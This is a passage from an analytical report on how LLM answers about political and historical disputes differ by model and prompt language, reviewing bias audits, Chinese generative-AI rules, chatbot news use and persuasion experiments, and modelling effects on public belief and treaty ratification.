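Kim and Kim (2025) named the two causes in *A Dual-Layered Evaluation of Geopolitical and Cultural Bias in LLMs*. Model bias is a tendency to answer from the perspective of the model's main training language, while inference bias is a tendency to answer from that of the question's language. They tested GPT-4 and four small models built mainly for Korean, Chinese, Japanese and English.

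The first part of the test had 70 factual questions in each of the four languages, such as "What is your country's international dialing code?" The language of the question mattered more than the choice of model. When asked in English, the Chinese model Qwen1.5 gave the American answer to 56% of the questions and the Chinese answer to 9%. The four small models were tested in 12 pairings of model and language where the question was not in the model's main language. In 11 of these, human raters found that the answers fitted the language of the question more often than the model's main language.

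This effect is strong but mostly harmless. The correct answer differs by country, as it does for emergency numbers, and the model was guessing where the user lived.

The second part covered four disputes, including who owns the islets that Korea calls Dokdo and Japan calls Takeshima, and whether the ancient kingdom of Goguryeo belongs to Korean or Chinese history. The model mattered more here. Bllossom, the Korean model, favoured Korea in 31 of its 48 answers about the three disputes that involve Korea. It did so in 7 of 12 answers in Korean and 9 of 12 in English, so its support for Korea didn't depend on the question being in Korean. The language did affect Qwen's answers about Goguryeo, which mostly favoured China when the question was in Chinese or even Korean, but never when it was in English.

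Kim and Kim conclude that both kinds of bias affect answers about disputes. The evidence is weak because the second part used only 16 questions per language, one answer to each, and models that are now old.

### How models describe political figures

Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger study, *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*. In late 2024, they had 19 models describe 3,991 politicians, activists and other public figures in up to six languages. In a new conversation, each model then rated how positively its own description portrayed the person. The first request resembles what an ordinary user might ask, so the test is more realistic than a political quiz.

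Both the language and the maker's region affected the portrayals. The main difference, which accounted for 54.7% of the variation, was between progressive, pluralist answers and conservative, nationalist ones. Answers in English, French and Spanish fell towards the progressive end, and answers in Arabic, Chinese and Russian fell towards the conservative end. Two models made for Arabic speakers, Jais from the United Arab Emirates and Silma from Saudi Arabia, were at the nationalist extreme.

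The sharpest contrast came from changing both the language and the assistant. American models asked in English were more positive about Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists, while Chinese models asked in Chinese were more positive about Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders. This comparison is close to what people in the two countries might see, but it can't show how much of the difference comes from the language.

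The averages by language and by region don't fully separate the causes either, because the researchers tested each model only in languages it officially supports, which covered 68 of the 114 possible model-language combinations. Three of the nine models that answered in Russian came from Russia, so the Russian-language average partly reflects Russian developers. Buyl and colleagues acknowledge that language and region are closely linked in their data.

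Models from the same country also differed. Google's Gemini was more favourable than other American models to figures associated with progressive values, while xAI's Grok was more favourable to those associated with national sovereignty. In China, Alibaba's Qwen looked more internationally oriented than Baidu's model, which seems to be aimed at the domestic market. These are differences in tone rather than fact. *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators* (Dolan, 2026) reports the view of Tijl De Bie, one of the researchers, that the effects may be small in isolation but substantial at the scale on which people use these models.

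### Whether models favour their makers' countries

A model's national origin did not determine its sympathies in the test in *Do language models favor their home countries?* (Chang, Weener and colleagues, 2025), where four models rated six leaders from 1 (very unfavourable) to 5 (very favourable) on four policy areas. The French model Mistral rated France's president, Emmanuel Macron, no higher than the other models did. DeepSeek rated Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin significantly higher than the three Western models did, but it consistently rated Macron above Xi. Of the countries and regions DeepSeek rated, Taiwan and Japan scored highest.

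The researchers also put the questions to DeepSeek and GPT-4o in Chinese. Ratings of Xi and China were higher than in English, and the overall pattern was similar in the two models. GPT-4o still rated Xi much lower than DeepSeek did. This comparison is close to a proper two-way design, and it shows a difference between the models that persists in both languages.

Chang and colleagues then tested whether models with a favourable view of a leader are more likely to accept flattering falsehoods, such as that Putin rides bears. Agreement rose with favourability, but the researchers had assigned the favourability in the prompt, so the result may show only that models play a role consistently.

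Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, found a much stronger preference in one Chinese model, and it appeared only after later training. They tested seven small models before and after that training, giving them short stories about a clash between two countries, such as one shooting down the other's aircraft, and asking which side had acted more justifiably. They swapped the countries' roles so that a model that favoured the defender would not appear to favour one country.

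Before it, Qwen 2.5 had no clear preference between China and other countries. Afterwards, the odds that it would choose China were about 18 to 1 in English and 7 to 1 in Chinese. For most of the other models, asking in Chinese moved the answers towards China, and Mistral's moved by a large amount. Mistral also leaned against France in English and slightly towards it in French. Both results are interactions, because the effect of the language depends on the model.

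The maker's nationality was still a poor predictor of a model's stance on China. In English, three other Chinese models were near neutral or slightly against China. The gap between Qwen and Yi, the Chinese model least favourable to China, was about seven times the average effect of switching from English to Chinese.

Two features of the test weaken its language results. Mistral usually tried to answer the English questions with something other than the two permitted options. The Chinese translations imitated the style of Xinhua, the state news agency, so some of the apparent effect of Chinese may come from the style. The study also doesn't rule out an influence from training text. A model may have a preference that a forced choice reveals only after later training, and Waight and colleagues showed that state-coordinated media can shift a model's answers.

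### Putting nine current models on one scale

*Cross-Model Audit*, a companion to the *Nature* study of state media, compares newer models in both languages. *Cross-Model Audit* treats each of nine models in English and in Chinese as a separate competitor, which makes 18. Two model judges read pairs of answers to 828 political prompts about six countries and decided which answer was more favourable. A method that also suits chess ratings turns these verdicts into a strength *s* for each competitor:

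chance that *i*'s answer is judged more favourable than *j*'s = *s*ᵢ ÷ (*s*ᵢ + *s*ⱼ)

If one competitor has a strength of 3 and another a strength of 1, the first wins 75% of the time. Some comparisons were between two models in the same language, and others were between one model's answers in both languages. Together, these comparisons place all 18 competitors on a single scale for each country. Separate contests in each language could rank the models but not show whether the winner in English was more favourable than the winner in Chinese.

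DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most favourable to China in both languages. Some of its English answers used official phrases such as "whole-process people's democracy". Like Assistant B in the invented table, it had a small gap between languages, so an audit that measured only that gap would rank it among the less worrying models.

One of the two judges was an older DeepSeek model, which may have affected the ranking. The researchers also dropped any prompt that a model refused in either language, so the scale doesn't measure what an assistant avoids discussing.

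An earlier, much smaller comparison found the same contrast between two Chinese assistants. Ülgen (2025), in *The World According to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, asked five models for their positions on ten disputed subjects. Qwen said in English that Russia's concerns about NATO's enlargement were "not entirely valid" in principle, but called them "reasonable" in Chinese. Doubao's English answers already followed official Chinese thinking so closely that Ülgen saw no need to repeat the test in Chinese.

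### National assistants and content rules

China's rules help explain why a Chinese assistant might give similar political answers in every language. The Interim Measures on generative AI, in effect since August 2023, cover services offered to the public inside China, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Providers must file services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people with the authorities. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, reports that 796 services had completed this process by the end of February 2026. Its *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026) records 72 more that the regulator announced in May.

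People in China can therefore choose among hundreds of approved services, but foreign ones are at a disadvantage. Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), a legal guide, explains that regulators review products built on foreign AI services more cautiously, partly because those services often lack controls on prohibited content.

The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard that supports the filing process, took effect in November 2025. Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek helped draft it. It lists 31 kinds of risk, including content that violates "socialist core values" by inciting subversion of the state or harming the national image. At least 90% of a model's sampled answers must contain none of them.

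The standard recommends testing a model on at least 500 questions it should refuse and at least 500 it should answer. The second set covers subjects such as China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", so an assistant that refused everything about China would fail. The questions must cover every language the service supports, so a service that answers in English must also pass in English. If companies follow these tests, the rules should make answers differ more between assistants than between languages.

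How strictly companies follow these rules is uncertain. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which translated the standard, says it is unclear how enforceable the stricter parts are in such a competitive industry. The rules apply to public services, but Bladon and Bent tested downloaded models without a service's filters, so people in China may see more uniform answers than that study suggests.

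Chinese development choices can affect people in other countries. Axios' *Chinese AI models push pro-China views* (2026) reports that Chinese models are gaining users around the world, partly because they cost less than American ones. When a company in another country builds a product on one of these models, the product still reflects the model's training, even though it isn't offered in China.

Russian speakers can choose domestic assistants from the search company Yandex and the bank Sberbank. These models officially supported only Russian and English when Buyl and colleagues tested them. The researchers suggest that Russian text may therefore influence YandexGPT more than a model such as Claude, which supports all six languages in the study.

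Other regional projects aim to represent local users better. The developers of Teuken, a German model, designed it to reflect European values better than models centred on English do. Buyl and colleagues found that it was a clear outlier in French and Spanish among the models they tested. They expect results like theirs to encourage governments to support home-grown models, especially where the main language has little training text. Such a model might preserve local knowledge that an American assistant omits, but it could also widen the gap between its users and neighbouring communities.

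The United States also sets a condition on content, though a narrower one. A July 2025 executive order requires AI companies that want federal business to keep their systems free from "top-down ideological bias", and gives diversity programmes as an example of biased ideology. In *It's Silly to Expect AI Will Be Shorn of Human Bias*, Humphreys (2025) sees a contradiction in demanding neutrality while dictating how models should discuss a political subject.

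### Free chatbots in fifteen countries

Most of these tests measure sympathy for a country or leader. *Evaluating Free AI Chatbots on Civic and Human-Rights Topics* (Dragomir, Autheman and colleagues, 2026) instead measured how well eight free chatbots informed people about 30 sensitive subjects in 15 countries, such as Britain's health service and India's caste system. For each subject, a local or specialist expert wrote or checked a short reference text. Other experts then scored the chatbots' answers from 1 to 5 on neutrality, accuracy, balance and tone.

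The choice of chatbot made about twice as much difference as the country. Average scores differed by almost a full point between chatbots, from 3.63 for Meta AI to 4.59 for Grok, and by about half a point between the better-served and worse-served countries. Britain, Spain, Brazil, Canada and Egypt averaged above 4.10, while Indonesia, Argentina and Mexico were at or slightly below 3.88.

All eight chatbots, however, had similar strong and weak regions. They did best on subjects that many international sources had covered, sometimes even in countries without a free press. Several described in detail how Egyptian police persecute gay people, because human rights groups have documented this for decades. On West Papua, where the Indonesian state faces a long-running independence movement, answers often mentioned "long-standing tensions" but left out many of the alleged abuses by security forces.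 Answers about Romania's hospitals described low spending and staff shortages but largely omitted the fires and corruption cases that Romanians know from the news.

The experts questioned the chatbots in English and in local languages, but the published scores combine the two, so they can't show whether an Indonesian speaker would get a fuller account of West Papua by asking in English.

### Which difference is larger

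For political questions about China, the choice of assistant seems to affect the answers more than the language does. DeepSeek V4 Pro leads in both languages, Doubao follows the official view even in English, and GPT-4o rates Xi much lower than DeepSeek does in both Chinese and English. Chinese models also differ greatly from one another, so the relevant choice is between particular assistants. Language still has an effect, which matters most for people who use an American assistant in Chinese, for example in Singapore or Canada.

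Language matters more than the choice of assistant where neighbouring communities use the same few assistants. In Chupilkin's test, the same models produced a 25-point gap between Russian and Ukrainian. For people inside Russia who use Yandex's or Sberbank's models, it is unclear which matters more, because the averages that Buyl and colleagues report combine the effects of language and model. In Korea, the small test by Kim and Kim suggests that the model influences answers about territorial and historical disputes more than the language does.

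The gap people experience also depends on what share of each community uses each assistant. In the invented table, if everyone in both communities used Assistant A, the two communities' answers would be 20 points apart. If 80% of the Chinese speakers switched to B, their average would rise to 0.8 × 74 + 0.2 × 50, or about 69, and the gap would almost double to 39 points, even though neither assistant's answers had changed.

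In Indonesia, Argentina and Mexico, using a better chatbot would improve the answers, but the eight that Dragomir and colleagues tested tend to be weak on the same subjects. Someone in Jakarta who compares two of them may find that they agree only because both leave out the same things.

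## Judging whether different answers move beliefs apart

Different answers in different languages can make communities' beliefs diverge only if people see the answers and change their minds because of them. Surveys and usage records show fairly well who sees the answers. Their effect on beliefs is harder to establish, because the closest evidence comes from studies of foreign television and from experiments in which a chatbot tries to persuade someone.

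### How many people ask

About 10% of people use chatbots for news each week, up from 7% in 2025, according to the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), which draws on an international survey. Only 1% call AI their main source of news, so most users also hear about events elsewhere. The growth came mainly from parts of Asia, Africa and Latin America and from southern and eastern Europe. Press Gazette reports that use for news is not rising in Britain and the United States.

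Use is 17% in the youngest age group and 5% in the oldest. It is 19% among people who are extremely interested in news and 7% among those who are not very interested. The people who see the most answers about current events are therefore often those who already follow the news, and they probably have more information to check an answer against.

Chatbot users also trust news from chatbots more than non-users do (44% compared with 17% in a Reuters Institute survey), though the survey can't show whether use leads to trust or the reverse. Across the 27 markets where the institute asked about sources, 9% of people used chatbots for news and 4% of people said they always or often clicked through to the original story. If those self-reports are accurate, a little under half of users regularly look at a source. Chatbot users were more likely than search engine users to say they clicked through to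 verify the news.

Measuring exposure by news use alone is too narrow, because someone who asks an assistant who invented the radio, or what happened at Jasenovac, probably wouldn't call that getting the news. The Pew Research Center's *Majorities of adults under 50 now use ChatGPT* (2026) reports that 44% of American adults ever use ChatGPT, and 61% of those under 30 do. Many of them may use it only for recipes or office emails. The share of Americans who see an assistant's answer to a disputed historical question must be below 44%, perhaps far below.

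### Which language people ask in

Over half of ChatGPT's active users now write mainly in a language other than English, most often Spanish, Portuguese or Arabic, according to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026). But bilingual people don't always ask questions in their first language.

Daepp and Slaughter (2026), in *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide*, studied 686,722 conversations that regular users of Microsoft's Copilot had between April and September 2024. For each country, they compared the share of users who wrote mostly in English with the estimated share of the population who know English. The share of users was smaller than the share of the population in Europe and the Americas, and larger in Asia and Africa.

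This may be because models perform poorly in local languages. On a test of general knowledge and reasoning, 15 models averaged 64.6% in the European and American languages, 58.1% in the Asian and Pacific ones and 41.3% in the African ones. Languages that scored below about 65% generally appeared less than a hundredth as often as English. Early users may also have known more English than other people in their countries. Models have improved since 2024. Arabic, which was rare in the Copilot data, is now among ChatGPT's leading languages, though the two products have different users.

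Students give similar reasons for switching languages. *From Access to Realized Affordances* (2026) reports on interviews with students in China, Japan and Mongolia. The Japanese students mostly wrote to global assistants in Japanese. Several Mongolian students said they got fuller or more reliable answers in English or Korean, and one had mostly switched to English because the Mongolian answers were poor. Students in China commonly used Chinese with domestic assistants and used English more often with some foreign ones, so those who changed language often changed assistant too.

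The language people use with a chatbot also depends on the subject. In *Generative AI Practices, Literacy, and Divides* (2025), almost all Italian chatbot users said they used Italian and 52% said they also used English, often keeping English for work and Italian for personal matters. In *Beyond Bilingual* (2026), 42 multilingual students, many of them from Curaçao and Aruba, chatted with an assistant about university and then about culture. Dutch and English made up 78.1% of messages in the first conversation and 67.4% in the second, where students used more Papiamento, the islands' own language. The overall drop could be due to chance, but it was larger and clearer among the 18 students who used a GPT model, from 91.9% to 71.9%.

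If that pattern holds more widely, people will tend to use their home language for questions about their own history and customs, which are the questions where answers differ most. Figures for overall English use would then understate how much the answers seen by different communities differ.

Emigrants also keep using their own languages. English accounted for 60.7% of the conversations in *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026), and much of the rest was in Persian, Chinese, Russian, French and Yoruba. The conversations come from a research collection that doesn't represent all Australian users, but they show that people in an English-speaking country may still receive the answer given in Russian or Persian.

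Suppose an assistant's Mongolian and English answers to a question are 20 points apart, and Mongolian speakers ask 40% of their questions in English. The average answer they receive then differs from the English one by 0.6 × 20, or 12 points. Switching to English brings the two communities' information closer together, but only because more Mongolian speakers get the English answer.

### Russian television across the Ukrainian border

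Long before chatbots, many people lived in one country and got their news from another. *Electoral Effects of Biased Media* (Peisakhin and Rozenas, 2018) examines a case in which geography created conditions close to an experiment. Russian television signals cross the border into Ukraine, but because of the terrain, some settlements receive them clearly while their neighbours receive nothing. The researchers compared how these places voted in Ukraine's 2014 presidential and parliamentary elections, shortly after Russia annexed Crimea. They also surveyed individuals about their viewing, attitudes and votes.

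Russian television substantially increased the average vote for pro-Russian candidates and parties. The evidence suggested that it changed viewers' attitudes as well as bringing existing supporters out to vote. Voters in places that had previously supported pro-Russian candidates were more likely to move towards Russia's position, while those who already disliked Russia either didn't move or moved the other way. The average rose because the area had historically leaned towards Russia.

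This result complicates the model in which everyone moves part of the way towards what they read. Suppose 70% of a town leans towards Russia and moves 6 points closer to Russia's position, while the other 30% moves 4 points away. The town's average moves 0.7 × 6 − 0.3 × 4 = 3 points towards Russia, but the two groups end up 10 points further apart. A researcher who compared only the averages of two language communities would record the 3-point shift and miss the 10-point increase in the gap within the town.

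An assistant's effect could be larger or smaller than television's. The Russian channels had what Peisakhin and Rozenas call a conspicuous political agenda, which opponents could recognise and reject. A user who doesn't know that an answer depends on its language has less reason to resist it, so the backlash might disappear. But an assistant usually discusses the conflict only when a user asks about it, whereas television covers it regardless. The elections also took place during a war, when people had unusual reasons to watch and to care.

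### Whether people compare sources

A Chinese speaker in Toronto who gets news through WeChat, a Russian speaker in Berlin who watches Moscow's channels and a Spanish speaker in Miami who relies on Spanish-language videos all live among people who get different news. This helps them only if they look at their neighbors' news as well as their own.

The chatbot studies suggest that bilingual people use both of their languages, but for reasons other than comparing the two accounts. The Mongolian students wanted better answers, and the Italians found English more reliable for some tasks and Italian more convenient. A person who switches permanently still sees only one account at a time.

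People sometimes use assistants to look beyond their usual sources. Among people who use chatbots for news, the Reuters Institute found that 33% ask them to assess how reliable a source is. This use ranked high in Hong Kong and Turkey, where the press is less free, and in Hungary and Romania, where trust in news is lower. The share who gave translation into their preferred language as a reason for using chatbots was also 33%. An assistant that translates a foreign report faithfully lets its reader see another community's account, which reading news in only one language rarely does.

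Knowing where an assistant comes from may not make people more sceptical. *The persuasive power of large language models* (Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst, 2026) found that a model's persuasiveness did not depend on whether people believed it was American or Chinese. A warning about political bias did have an effect in an experiment by DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in which 2,144 Americans talked to ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held. Those told beforehand that the model was biased against their party were persuaded 28% less and argued back more. Because ChatGPT was correcting real mistakes, the warning also made people less willing to accept accurate information.

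### When a chatbot tries to persuade

In most experiments on AI and opinion, researchers tell a chatbot to change someone's mind. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports one such experiment, in which people rated their agreement with statements on British political issues before and after a conversation. GPT-4o moved them 2.94 percentage points more in conversation than with a single written message. This made conversation 41% more persuasive, so the conversation moved people about 10 points and the message about 7. A month later, 36% to 42% of the conversation's effect remained.

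Other results are of similar size. Smithsonian Magazine's *Can chatting with an AI bot shift our political beliefs* reports that chatbots moved voters' ratings of candidates by about ten points on average before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, more than in a comparable American test. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* estimates that political advertising realistically changes vote choice by less than one percentage point. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found that models were more persuasive than a group of skilled human persuaders that included four world debating champions.

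Such conversations can also bring people closer together. In *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, Walter (2025) found that talking to a chatbot reduced polarisation among Americans over the war in Ukraine by 20 percentage points, and that the effect persisted for a month.

All these studies put people into a conversation they might never have started. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested how much that matters. They randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot. The third also used an ordinary chatbot, then had a single conversation in which it openly tried to persuade them.

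Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion on a yes/no question about the policy by 1 percentage point, while the one open conversation moved it by 21. In standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's attitudes vary, the shifts were 0.034 and 0.36, so the open conversation was about ten times as effective on that scale. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users into a debate.

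A slanted factual answer falls between these two conditions. As in the covert condition, the user isn't expecting an argument and may not notice the slant. But the covert chatbot had to wait for the policy to come up, whereas a person who asks how many people died in an airstrike has raised the subject and wants the answer. In that respect, the person is closer to the group that had the open conversation, although the assistant isn't trying to persuade anyone and the exchange may last only one paragraph.

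The covert chatbot also differed in direction, because it argued against whatever each person believed and so pushed supporters and opponents of the policy towards one another. An assistant whose answers depend on the prompt language gives roughly the same slant to everyone who asks in that language, often one that many of them already share. It may make people more certain while changing few minds on each side, which the 1-point result can't show.

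Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion*, argues that if AI were as persuasive in the world as in studies, its effects should be visible by now, and finds no evidence that they are. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, likewise expects real-world influence to be harder to achieve than the experiments suggest. Their arguments count most against a sudden, deliberate swing in opinion, such as a campaign might want, and less against a slow, unintended drift, which could be too small for ordinary polls to detect.

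### When nobody is trying to persuade

*How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (Shu, Karell and colleagues, 2026) came much closer to the situation of someone looking up a fact. The researchers had 1,912 Americans read short summaries of two events, a general strike in Seattle in 1919 and student protests in 1968 that led universities to create ethnic studies departments. Some read summaries from Wikipedia, and others read summaries by GPT-4o that were factually accurate but framed the events differently. The researchers then asked about related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate, and scored the answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

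| Summary | Average opinion |
|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 |
| GPT-4o, no political instructions | 3.57 |
| GPT-4o, told to take a liberal view | 3.67 |
| GPT-4o, told to take a conservative view | 3.36 |

Readers of the ordinary GPT-4o summaries were 0.1 points more liberal than readers of Wikipedia. The scale spans 4 points, so this equals 2.5 points on a scale from 0 to 100. The comparison is especially useful because the assistant may replace Wikipedia as a source.

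The result is less certain than the headline figure suggests. When Shu and colleagues looked at liberals, moderates and conservatives separately, they found no significant effect of the ordinary summaries in any group, and a further analysis found moderate evidence that there was none. The study covered only two events and measured opinions straight after reading. It also asked what people thought about strikes in general, not what they believed had happened in Seattle, and two groups could disagree about strikes while agreeing completely about what happened.

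Even so, it shows how the choice of facts could affect beliefs even when every statement is true. AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) quotes a similar warning that persuasive arguments made of accurate claims can mislead by what they omit. The Russian and English answers about the radio also differ in what they omit.

Conversations without a persuasive goal can move opinion too. In *DeliberationBench* (2026), people discussed policy questions with a language model, and their views changed by an average of 0.94 points on one set of questions and 1.30 on another, on a 0-to-10 scale. These averages count movement in either direction, so the group's net shift could be smaller, or even zero if opposite changes cancelled out. The pattern of changes resembled that of deliberative polls, in which people read about an issue and then discuss it with one another.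 Those polls reduced partisan polarisation, but the researchers found no evidence that the conversations with models did.

People may also act on an assistant's advice without changing how they understand the world. Gorodnichenko and Heil (2026), in *What Would Jeeves Do*, had some of about 4,000 Americans talk with an assistant about inflation for up to five minutes. The conversation affected how people turned their expectations into spending plans, but it left their explanations of inflation and their grasp of economic concepts largely unchanged. Most of those who used the assistant had asked about their household budgets. People with a practical question may take the recommendation and pay little attention to the explanation behind it.

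The evidence on false statements is less reassuring. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued for or against it. The models could substantially raise belief as well as lower it, and people whose model promoted the theory trusted AI more afterwards than people whose model debunked it. A later correction reversed the increase in belief. Telling the model to use only accurate information made it much less effective at promoting the theories. That instruction might help less with a false claim that a model has learned from state media, because the model may be unable to identify the claim as false.

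### An experiment across languages

None of these experiments gave people answers that an assistant had produced in different languages and then measured whether their beliefs diverged. Liu and colleagues varied where people thought a model came from, which tests readers' attitudes to the source but not the effect of the prompt language on the content.

Researchers could test this directly without much difficulty. They could collect an assistant's Russian and Ukrainian answers to the same question, have translators put each into the other language, and randomly assign Russian and Ukrainian speakers to read one of the two in their own language. If the originally Russian answer led to different beliefs than the originally Ukrainian one in both communities, the content would be responsible. If it did so in only one community, that community's prior views would probably explain why, as they did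 near the border. Another group in each community could read a news report that its members would ordinarily see, to show whether the assistant widens or narrows the gap in beliefs between the communities.

The test would need about 3,200 readers across its four main groups. The ordinary history summaries had an effect of 0.14 standard deviations, and researchers need about 800 people in each group they compare to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size. They would also have to contact the readers again after some weeks, since fragmentation means a lasting change.

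### A rough estimate

Until someone runs that test, a simple multiplication gives a sense of scale:

shift in a community's average = share who use the assistant × average shift among users

If 10% of a community use an assistant for the subject, and its answers shift those users' beliefs by 5 points on a scale from 0 to 100, the community's average shifts by 0.5 points. Both inputs are illustrative. The 10% matches the share of people who use assistants for news each week, and the 5 points are an assumption.

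The experiments suggest other values for the second number:

| Shift among users | Where the number comes from | Community shift if 10% use it | If 40% use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | Eight weeks of covert argument | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| 2.5 points | One GPT-4o history summary in place of Wikipedia's | 0.25 | 1 |
| 5 points | Assumed | 0.5 | 2 |
| 10 points | One persuasive conversation on a British issue | 1 | 4 |
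| 21 points | One persuasive conversation on an economic policy | 2.1 | 8.4 |

The rows use different measures, so the table shows only orders of magnitude. The second row deserves the most weight because nobody in that experiment was trying to persuade the reader. Few people would have conversations like those in the last two rows about the invention of the radio or a battle of 1915.

The gap between two communities' beliefs depends on how the assistant shifts each of them. If 10% of each community uses the assistant and it moves those users 5 points away from the other community, the two averages end up 1 point further apart. If it moves both groups of users 5 points in the same direction, the gap stays the same. In Chupilkin's test, the Russian and Ukrainian answers about Ukraine both favoured Ukraine, so they could bring Russian speakers closer to Ukrainian speakers even though the answers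 differed.

Ordinary polls would miss changes this small. Suppose half of a community accepts some claim, and assistants change that share by half a percentage point. Two polls would need about 157,000 respondents each to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. The lack of visible effects so far is therefore good evidence against large shifts in whole populations, but it can't rule out small ones.

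### What would make the effect larger or smaller

Wider use is the simplest way for the effect to grow. If 40% of a community relied on an assistant for a subject, every figure in the 10% column would be four times as large. Any effect should appear first among young people, who already use chatbots for news about three times as much as the oldest group.

Repetition could matter too. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* found that people who repeatedly interact with a biased AI become more biased themselves. Karell thinks the effect of the history summaries could compound in the same way, according to AlphaGalileo's *AI’s hidden bias*. But people also forget some of what they read. If a person reads one slanted answer a month, each answer shifts their beliefs by 2.5 points, and 40% of the accumulated shift survives from one month to the next,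 the total levels off at 2.5 ÷ (1 − 0.4), or about 4.2 points. On these assumptions, repetition less than doubles the effect, and the small result after eight weeks of covert argument is a reason not to assume much more.

Answers can also reach people who never asked. Daepp and Slaughter found that in two-thirds of countries, schoolwork was the main use for most of the users they studied, and that it was especially common in poorer countries. A pupil may repeat an assistant's account in an essay, and a teacher or journalist who relies on an assistant can pass its account to a whole class or readership. If each user in the 10% example passed half of their 5-point shift to two people who don't use the assistant, the community's average would move by 0.1 × 5 + 0.2 × 2.5, or 1 point instead of 0.5. A mistake may spread further through textbooks and newspapers, but other people also have a chance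 to notice it there.

Several things would reduce the effect. Bilingual people may ask in English, and people who follow the news have other accounts to compare. Many users will read a correction later. The assistant's answer may also be close to what the person would have found in a newspaper or on Wikipedia, in which case using the assistant changes nothing, even if the answer is slanted.

Prior knowledge probably matters most. The persuasion experiments mainly concern opinions on policies and candidates, where people often start with a view. Someone who has never heard of a particular airstrike may adopt whatever death toll the assistant gives. If the Hebrew answer gives 8 deaths and the Arabic answer 12, two such readers' estimates could differ by the full 4. The average difference between the communities would still be tiny, because few people ask about any one strike, but those who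 do may include the people who write about it.

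## Judging the effect on international agreement and public debate

When two communities hold different beliefs about a fact, the difference does political harm only if some argument or agreement between them depends on that fact. Governments often sign treaties while their publics disagree about many things, so it matters which facts the two sides need to share, and who on each side needs to share them.

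### What the two sides have to accept

People can argue or bargain from propositions they all accept for the purposes of the conversation, whether or not they privately believe them. Linguists call these propositions common ground, an idea that *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* traces to the philosopher Robert Stalnaker. Two delegations discussing compensation for an airstrike can work from a figure of ten deaths, even if one privately thinks there were eight and the other twelve.

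They can do this only if both know the figure is in dispute. If a Turkish speaker and a Kurdish speaker have each asked an assistant about the strike, and neither knows the other got a different answer, each will assume everyone accepts the figure they were given.

### Leaving the facts to experts

On technical subjects, governments often rely on specialists. Haas (1992), in the journal essay *Introduction*, calls a group of such specialists an epistemic community. Its members have recognised expertise and share values, beliefs about causes, standards for judging evidence and a policy goal.

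These specialists gain influence when governments are uncertain. A government that doesn't understand what is happening to the ozone layer, for example, can't tell where its own interest lies, so it asks people who understand the problem. If specialists in several countries agree on the causes, their governments start to define their interests in compatible ways. Specialists who then take posts in ministries and international secretariats can make that influence last. Contributors to the issue traced the part such groups played in negotiations on ozone, whaling, nuclear arms control and trade in services.

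This route to agreement depends little on what the public reads. Chemists in Moscow and Ottawa can judge a measurement by the same standards, whatever an assistant tells their neighbours. Differing answers would interfere only if officials started asking assistants instead of specialists, or if a misinformed public made the specialists' advice too politically difficult to follow.

Haas accepts that power limits what experts can achieve. In one of the cases, economists' agreement shaped the settlement after the Second World War only on issues outside the main political fights. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, adds that most research on epistemic communities has looked narrowly at groups of scientists, usually one case at a time. This research shows that expert agreement can help produce a treaty, but not how often it does.

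### What a public will ratify

Outside those technical areas, voters matter more. *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (Putnam, 1988) describes negotiation as a two-level game. A leader bargains with foreign governments at one table and with parties, interest groups and voters at home at another, and a deal needs approval at both. Putnam calls approval at home "ratification". It may be a formal vote, but it can also fail because unions won't cooperate or public opinion turns against the deal.

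A country's win-set is the set of deals it would ratify, and two countries can agree only where their win-sets overlap. Britain and Argentina reached several tentative agreements before the Falklands war of 1982, but one side or the other rejected each of them for domestic reasons.

Putnam is mainly concerned with conflicting interests, but a belief about a fact can shrink a win-set too. Suppose one state has agreed to compensate another for an airstrike. The attacking state's public will pay at most $120,000 for each death, and the other public will accept no less than $100,000. A deal is possible if

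120,000 × deaths according to the first public ≥ 100,000 × deaths according to the second

If one public will pay up to $120,000 per death and the other will accept no less than $100,000, they can reach a deal when they agree on the death toll. For ten deaths, any total from $1 million to $1.2 million would work. But if the first public believes eight people died and the second believes twelve, the first will pay at most $960,000 and the second will demand at least $1.2 million. They cannot settle, even though they could still agree on an amount per death. A deal becomes impossible once the first public's death toll is more than about 17% below the second's. GPT-3.5's death tolls were about a third lower in the attacker's language, so publics that fully believed them could not settle on these terms.

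Few publics would take their figures entirely from an assistant. If a tenth of each public did so and everyone else believed that ten people died, a payment of $1.1 million would still satisfy 90% of each. The small shifts in belief that experiments suggest would therefore matter mainly when a vote is close or approval requires a large majority, such as the two-thirds needed for treaties in the US Senate.

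A failed ratification also damages trust. Putnam distinguishes a government that chooses to break its word from one that can't keep it, which he calls involuntary defection. The other side may be unable to tell which has happened, and is more likely to suspect cheating if it doesn't know that the first government's voters have heard a different account of the facts.

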